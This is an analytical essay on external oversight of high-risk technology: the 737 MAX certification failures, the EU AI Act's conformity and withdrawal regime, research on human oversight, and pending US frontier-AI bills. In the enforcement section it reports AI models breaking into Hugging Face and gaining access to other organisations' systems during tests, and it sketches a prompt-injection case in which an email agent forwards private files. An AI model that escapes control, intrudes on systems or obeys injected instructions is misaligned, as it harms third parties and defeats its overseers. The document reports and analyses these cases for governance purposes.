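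The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the work went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. These figures appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers. They had to examine all the work the FAA had not delegated and audit the 1,500 people in Boeing's unit, across five families of aircraft.

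### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they were mounted differently. This changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The software moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air.

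At first MCAS worked only at high speed, in tight turns that an airliner would seldom make. Then test flights showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably when close to stalling at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

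Boeing had commercial reasons to present MCAS as a minor change. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut its price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. The cuts would have totalled between $200 million and nearly $400 million across the aircraft Southwest had ordered or could order.

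Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information was scattered across several documents and groups that were not in contact with one another. The agency first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated those too. The panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

### What the safety assessment missed

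Boeing's engineers had analysed the risks of Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of any revision after C. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to repeat the analysis.

The assessment rated an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. Boeing met this limit by multiplying the probability of a malfunction by 1 in 1,000, its estimate of how often the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. This made a malfunction probability of 1 in 10,000 low enough. The panel did not consider this a standard method. It thought FAA guidance gave the 1-in-1,000 figure to help engineers choose test flights, not to lower the estimated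 risk of a failure.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time the stabilizer would move only about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could easily correct. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". At least four authorized representatives knew about this test. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

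The engineers also examined what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working while the other gave false readings. They had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. As a result, the analysis left out a simpler case, in which one sensor gave false readings and MCAS acted on them.

A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. On the aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabilizer. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on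 board.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review panel, warned that complying with every applicable regulation does not necessarily make an aircraft safe. One of the rules had made the single-sensor failure easier to miss. Boeing had certified the MAX as a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967, so the assessment focused on what had changed and what the changes affected. The sensors fell outside that focus because they had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS.

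### The grounding and the return of delegation

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual, but it let the MAX keep flying. In a risk analysis that December, the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix to MCAS. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

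The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA set up a board of independent specialists to evaluate the redesigned software, and the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the board's work. When the FAA lifted the order in November 2020, it required software that compared both sensors, acted only once per event and could not overpower the pilot. Airlines also had to change some wiring and give pilots simulator training. The veto therefore made the aircraft safer, but only after two crashes had revealed the missing information.

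In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and significant changes to them. Before the agency delegates findings on critical design features, its own staff must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA also approves each of the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties.

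The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing certify that each finished MAX was fit to fly, a separate task from approving the design. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that Boeing and government inspectors began alternating weeks on the final checks in September 2025, and that the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing in July 2026 after finding that both were reaching similar results. By then the FAA had raised the production cap to 47.

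The alternating weeks resembled the re-checks in Gujarat, except that Boeing presumably knew in advance whose week it was. The FAA kept its power over designs throughout. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), it certified the largest version, the MAX 10, in October 2026 after years of delay, and the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet.

Boeing and FAA officials had to explain their decisions, but mostly after the crashes. The House committee held five hearings and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. The FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, acknowledged to the committee that MCAS should have been designated safety-critical. It was harder to identify anyone at Boeing who was accountable for the software. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could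 activate repeatedly. He said of the programme's engineers that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors charged one employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

### Did delegation turn an outside check into an inside one?

Boeing was "effectively auditing its own design", according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. Although the FAA was external to Boeing, most of the people making its findings were Boeing employees. In ISO/IEC's terms, their checks were first-party, even though they acted with government authority. In a 2016 survey of authorized representatives, 39% of those who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting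 it. A supporter of the strict definition can argue that the fault was the lack of an outside check, and that the same worry applies to self-assessment under the EU's AI Act.

This explains much, but the FAA remained legally responsible for the certificate. It chose what to delegate, could take any task back, and could have refused to certify the MAX. Excluding every regulator that delegates from the strict definition would exclude most of the world's aviation authorities. If the definition includes them, then the FAA governed the MAX as an accountable outside authority with a full veto and still approved a dangerous aircraft.

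Critics of the strict definition can add that the FAA would have depended on Boeing even without delegation, because the agency's 24 engineers would still have learned about MCAS from Boeing's documents, simulators and test pilots. Delegation also has a better record than the MAX alone suggests. From 2010 to 2018, when the FAA was already using it heavily, US airlines had one passenger death.

The evidence supports the critics on this point, because Boeing's representatives had noticed the problems that mattered. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation, but colleagues discounted them. Boeing's procedures required representatives to try to resolve such questions inside the unit first. They could contact the FAA only on narrow technical points,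 and then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation. An FAA engineer who had heard either concern in time could have demanded an analysis and withheld the certificate until it arrived. A draft bill in Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could hear such concerns directly.

The FAA also needed evidence that did not come through Boeing, because a veto is much more useful to a regulator that can test a manufacturer's assumptions itself. The review panel pointed out that test pilots, unlike airline crews, know which malfunction is coming and how to respond. It recommended using ordinary captains and first officers with a range of experience to assess pilot training. If the FAA had put such crews in a simulator and made one sensor fail without warning, it could have checked the four-second assumption without relying on Boeing's judgement.

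But information would not have been enough in every case. The House committee describes FAA managers who overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. After the Lion Air crash, the agency kept the MAX in service despite its own estimate of further crashes. These cases support the strict side's demand that identifiable officials answer for decisions, since better tests do little if managers can ignore them without having to explain why.

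### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator would lack the agreed limits on risk that the FAA had, and it would oversee systems that are harder to predict. Boeing's engineers could work out what MCAS would do with a given sensor reading, but AI developers often cannot predict how a model will respond to a new request. A regulator could therefore miss a danger even if a developer told it everything it knew, so independent testing matters even more for AI than for aircraft.

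AI failures are also harder to see than airliner crashes. A crash is public and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders, but if a model helps someone plan an attack, there may be no evidence linking the model to it.

The rule about new versions of old aircraft is probably the closest parallel, because developers update models far more often than Boeing updates the 737. Suppose a regulator has approved a model that drafts emails, and the developer now wants to let it send them. If the regulator examines only the new feature, it may find that the model sends emails correctly. But the model may always have tended to follow instructions hidden in the messages it reads. That did little harm while a person checked every draft. Once the model can send emails, a stranger could use that flaw to make it forward a company's private files.

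## The EU AI Act: self-assessment backed by a power of withdrawal

Under the EU's AI Act, many companies check their own products, much as Boeing's staff checked the MAX. Public authorities can take a product off the market if it proves unsafe or breaks the rules. The Act has one set of rules for AI systems with "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or border control, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on models through its AI Office.

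Only the rules on models are fully in force. The main high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cooley says it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready, and the Commission's original proposal had tied the length of the delay to their progress.

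### How a hiring program reaches the market

Suppose a company in Lyon develops software that ranks job applicants. New York's law would put no duties on the company and would require employers to arrange an audit. The AI Act puts most of the duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text.

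The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from normal use and from misuse it can reasonably expect. For example, the software might mark down women who took a career break, or an employer might use the scores to decide whom to dismiss. The provider must design these risks out as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot remove, and give employers the information they need to use the software safely. It then tests the software against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

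The Act requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no figure. The Lyon company could require women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's, or it could choose 70% and write down why. The Act in effect makes each provider set its own pass mark, whereas New York's law has none. Official standards may later narrow providers' choice.

The provider must also examine its training data for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus extended the legal basis for using personal data in some bias checks. The extension may help providers avoid the gaps in data on race and sex that spoiled many of the New York audits.

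Before the first sale, the provider writes technical documentation showing how the software meets each requirement, and it keeps the documents available to national authorities for ten years. The software must record events automatically, and the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A written quality system sets out which managers and staff are responsible for what, so an inspector can find out years later who was supposed to test for bias, even if that person has left.

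The last step before sale is the conformity assessment. For hiring software, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", which means that the provider does the assessment itself and no outsider has to examine the software before employers start using it. The provider's staff confirm that the quality system meets the Act's requirements, compare the technical documentation with the rules, and check that they developed the software as the documents describe. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the system.

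### When an outside body must check

For some systems, a *notified body* does the assessment. This is an independent organisation, often a private testing company, that a national authority has approved for the purpose.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and most other stand-alone high-risk uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
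| Biometric systems where standards are missing or the provider did not fully apply them | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, when the outside procedure applies | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| AI in some regulated products, such as lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation, and continues to supervise the quality system after approving it. It can ask for further tests or run its own. If it refuses a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. This gives a private firm a veto, which no auditor in New York or Gujarat had.

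The notified body is less independent than this power suggests. The provider may choose any notified body and pays it directly, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors under the old system. The Act limits shopping around to some extent. A provider may not send the same application to two bodies at once, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. National authorities can also withdraw a lax body's approval. But nobody assigns bodies to providers at random or routinely repeats their tests, both of which the researchers did in Gujarat.

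According to the German standards organisation VDE, a provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", unless it planned and documented the change beforehand. An unplanned change counts as substantial if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. In practice, the provider makes that judgment first. Boeing's engineers made a similar judgment when they decided which parts of an old aircraft a new function affected.

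### Taking a system off the market

A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the provider does nothing, the national market surveillance authority, which also deals with unsafe toys and electrical goods, can intervene.

If an authority suspects that a system is dangerous, it evaluates the system. It can demand the documentation and the training data, and under stricter conditions the source code. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. The Commission and the other member states normally have three months to object. If none objects, authorities across the EU must take similar measures, and if one does, the Commission decides whether the ban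 or restriction is justified.

An authority can also require action against a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, a possibility the chair of the 737 MAX review panel had warned about.

On paper, the national authority meets the strict definition because it is external, has a veto, can check the company's own account, and makes decisions that can be challenged in court. However, it normally acts after the sale. If the Lyon company's software has been rejecting qualified women for a year, a recall protects next year's applicants but does little for the women who have already missed out on a job.

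The power also depends on authorities using it, and many governments were slow to prepare. Only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The deadline was August 2025. No authority can yet withdraw a system for failing the main high-risk requirements, because those do not apply until the end of 2027.

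### The person watching the system

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. This does not meet the strict definition's demand for an identifiable person who answers for decisions, because the overseer has a different job.

The provider must design the system so that the overseer can understand what it does well and badly, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it with a button or something similar. The design must also help the overseer "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the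 law can waive this for police and border authorities.

At an employer using the Lyon company's software, the overseer would probably be a recruiter who works for the employer, decides about one applicant at a time and answers to her manager. An official at the market surveillance authority works for the public and decides whether anyone may go on using the software. The official has to give reasons, the company can contest them in court, and a minister may have to defend the decision in parliament. The recruiter could do her job perfectly even if no one had ever justified putting the software on the market.

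Article 14 also doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such. It doesn't require a developer that releases a frontier model to appoint an overseer for it, though a company that builds the model into a high-risk product must design the product so that a person can oversee it.

### How well do overseers catch mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these requirements with research on how people behave and concluded that people mostly cannot meet them. They are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and they often make the result worse when they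 override it.

Green's second conclusion matters more for the dispute about governance. He argues that requiring oversight can make things worse overall, because it reassures the public about an algorithm that an agency should never have adopted. The agency and the vendor can both blame the official who made the final decision.

Experiments published since then mostly support him on people's abilities. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82% and 46% of the time, so even they gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

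The Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a situation similar to the Lyon example in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the advice.

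*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. But where people were better at the task than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. An overseer who is better at the task than the AI may therefore improve the results, at least while that remains true. The experiments mostly measured ordinary accuracy, so they are weak evidence about the stop button, which someone may need once in five years, when a system is failing in a way that anyone can see.

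Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the decision. The AI Act partly does this, since the provider documents and assesses oversight measures. But it doesn't expressly require an experiment in which real recruiters try to catch planted errors. A market surveillance authority could ask for one, and it would cost little compared with developing the software.

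### Blame without control

The overseer may also end up taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

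One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to take over an aircraft they no longer understood. They made serious mistakes, and public accounts focused on those. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

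The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a harder case. A test car driven by Uber's software hit her while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the driver to intervene. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have braked if she had been watching the road. Elish's point still applies in part, because Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, and had removed a safeguard against her lapses.

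A recruiter could be in the same position. If her employer gives her 240 rejections to review in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each, assuming she takes no breaks. The Act gives her the authority to overturn any of them and requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and support. But with two minutes per rejection and no view of how the software works, her authority is mostly nominal. Her initials will still be on the file if an applicant later proves discrimination.

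### The Code of Practice

General-purpose models come under different rules, which apply directly to developers. Every developer must document its models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk.

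The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Most leading developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects such developers to have found another way to cover the same three chapters. Unlike the White House accord, the Code is a voluntary way to meet a binding duty.

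The safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff. A developer may skip the outside tests if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a serious search. The exception for developers who cannot find evaluators could matter a great deal, since so few people are qualified to do this work.

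The developer still chooses the evaluator, as Anthropic chose METR. But a signatory sends the AI Office a report on its evaluations and its reasons for releasing the model, and the office has legal powers that no reader of METR's work had. The developer does not need the office's approval before release, so this is not licensing.

### The Commission's powers

The duties on models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That year gives a rough idea of what binding rules achieve when nobody can enforce them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers published only sketchy information about their training data, and some published none. Some of them may have been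 acting legally, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, access a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million.

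The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Under the Act it may "request" these measures, but the request is binding in the sense that a developer can be fined for ignoring it. A very rich developer could in theory pay the fine and keep selling the model, though it would be openly defying the EU in one of its largest markets.

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, and the commissioner responsible for these decisions is Henna Virkkunen. Members of the European Parliament can question her, and Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. By contrast, Anthropic had no published rule to rely on when the US Department of Commerce restricted Fable 5.

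### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has used its power to demand information. Mätzler, whose company represents AI developers in the EU, says the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some went to developers of the "most advanced" models, but did not name them. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright.

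OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". In extreme cases, he added, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (both remarks quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

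OpenAI and Anthropic sent documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and followed up with formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which draws on Euronews reporting. In November the Commission asked further questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

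Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not announced a recall, a restriction or a fine against any developer of a general-purpose model.

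Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, and imposing a restriction before the companies had replied would have invited the same criticism as the American directive. The threat may also already be having some effect, since developers know that a vague answer can lead to a fine. But nobody outside the Commission and the companies can check this, because neither has published the replies.

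### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The investigations may fail because the Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market. Both sets of incidents happened during testing, and lawyers told reporters in October that the Commission could therefore lack authority over them.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An escape that nobody intended, in which a model breaks into another company's computers, fits that definition poorly even though it happens outside the laboratory.

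The Commission has better arguments. If a company had already released the model involved, it would struggle to invoke the exemption for models not yet on the market. A developer that sells any powerful model in the EU also has to assess and reduce that model's risks, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of that assessment. On this view, the escape is evidence about how the company manages the models it sells, even if the law does not cover the test itself.

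If the Commission loses this argument, the law will have a gap where some of the greatest dangers may arise. Developers use their strongest models internally for months before release, and the power to withdraw a model from the market doesn't apply to models that haven't been placed on it.

### Is the Commission dependent on the companies?

Sawaf objects to the Act's dependence on developers' cooperation. He accepts that regulators can penalise a company or ban a product, and that "these are not trivial powers", but says regulators act on a system's outputs, after the harm, because they cannot reach the processes inside it.

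That underestimates the Act, because the Commission may examine the model itself. Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July, including rules on access through the interfaces that software developers use to connect to a model. The Act also mentions source code as a means of access. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, whereas METR had no remedy when Anthropic turned down a request.

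The Commission can also get information from sources other than the developer. It has opened a complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable, because an engineer at an AI company who has seen a suppressed test result can report it to the AI Office without asking a manager. That would have been hard for the Boeing representatives who had doubts about MCAS.

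Sawaf's argument is stronger on what happens in practice. An evaluator working through an interface tests whatever model the company has connected to it, and has to trust that it is the one customers use. The articles on models don't provide for unannounced visits to a developer's offices, which the Commission can make in competition cases. Three European campaign groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, made a related complaint in an open letter that Uuk describes. They wrote that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

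The letter's authors want the Commission to use every power it has, up to removal from the market, so they do not share Sawaf's view that the whole approach is misconceived. Their remedy is more inspectors. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people, and the Associated Press counted 38. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing alone was larger and still missed MCAS. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

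Even if the Commission hired them, it would still rely on companies for access. But under the Act, as in drug approval, a company that refuses to cooperate can lose its market. A company that appears to cooperate but leaves something out is harder to deal with, because the Commission needs people who can tell when an answer is incomplete.

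## Bills before the US Congress: who may block a model, and on what proof

The United States has no statute written to give an agency the kind of power over general-purpose models that the European Commission now has. Members of Congress have proposed three texts that would do so, and Anthropic has circulated a fourth. All four require people outside the company to evaluate the most powerful models and provide some way of stopping a dangerous one. They differ on who has to prove what, and on whether customers can use the model in the meantime.

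### Four texts

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists two more Republicans and another Democrat as sponsors. Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

The other two congressional texts are the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. The Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released the first as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the second the next day. Anthropic had been showing its own draft to lawmakers before Politico published it on 16 October.

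None of these bills is law. Any that are not enacted will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three congressional texts. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines the fourth. The table draws on both articles and, where noted, on the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

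| Text | Who evaluates | Who sets the standard | Approval before release? | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verification organisations (licensed, in the July version) | No binding federal safety standards | No | The Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | The regulator, when it decides on approval | Yes | The regulator, by withholding approval |
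| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government staff inside the companies | The government | Tests first, but no general licence | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Nobody in government | No | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |

### What three states already require

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed their own laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank the American Enterprise Institute, describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under SB 53, leading developers must report severe incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and publish documents explaining how they follow best practices for safety. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil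 penalties from companies that break it, as TechBriefly (2025) reported when the governor signed it.

SB 53 is binding, but it does not let a state official block a release. If the developer in the invented case were in California, it would have to publish its safety documents, but the chief executive could still release the model on Monday.

Congress can preempt, or displace, state laws, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have preempted laws of this kind. In a statement issued by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, argued for uniform national standards over a patchwork of fifty state laws. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement on an earlier draft but objected to the preemption and complained that whistleblowers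 would have no way to report a violation.

All three congressional texts now leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Anthropic's draft would displace the three frontier laws but not others, such as child-safety laws. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, told his followers that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is today. If he is right, the draft would create one outside authority that can stop a release and take that power away from several others.

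Preemption would also end a useful experiment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### Licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) details how private evaluators could work under a federal licence. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and its duties vary with the developer's size.

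A developer counts as "large" if it has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed that framework. The auditor's pay must not depend on the result. A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. This goes beyond the White House accord, under which an auditor might check only whether the company's controls work as designed.

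A developer counts as very large only if it passes both financial thresholds. A company that had spent $20 billion on a model for its own researchers but had sold almost nothing would not need a licensed evaluator, even though the evaluators' duties expressly cover a developer's internal use of its models.

The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", taking account of how likely and how large each is. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which a model helps someone make chemical, biological or cyber weapons, or escapes its developer's control.

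Suppose evaluators think the model from the invented case will save ten lives a year by speeding up medical research. They also see a 1 in 500 chance each year that it will enable an attack on a city's water supply that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is two lives a year, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is 20 lives a year and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite verdicts under the same law.

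Much therefore depends on the evaluators' methods. Each evaluator applying for a licence must submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it will use, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, decides whether the plan is good enough. The Secretary of Commerce appoints this official without a Senate vote. The government sets minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, but private organisations propose most of what a developer's safeguards have to achieve.

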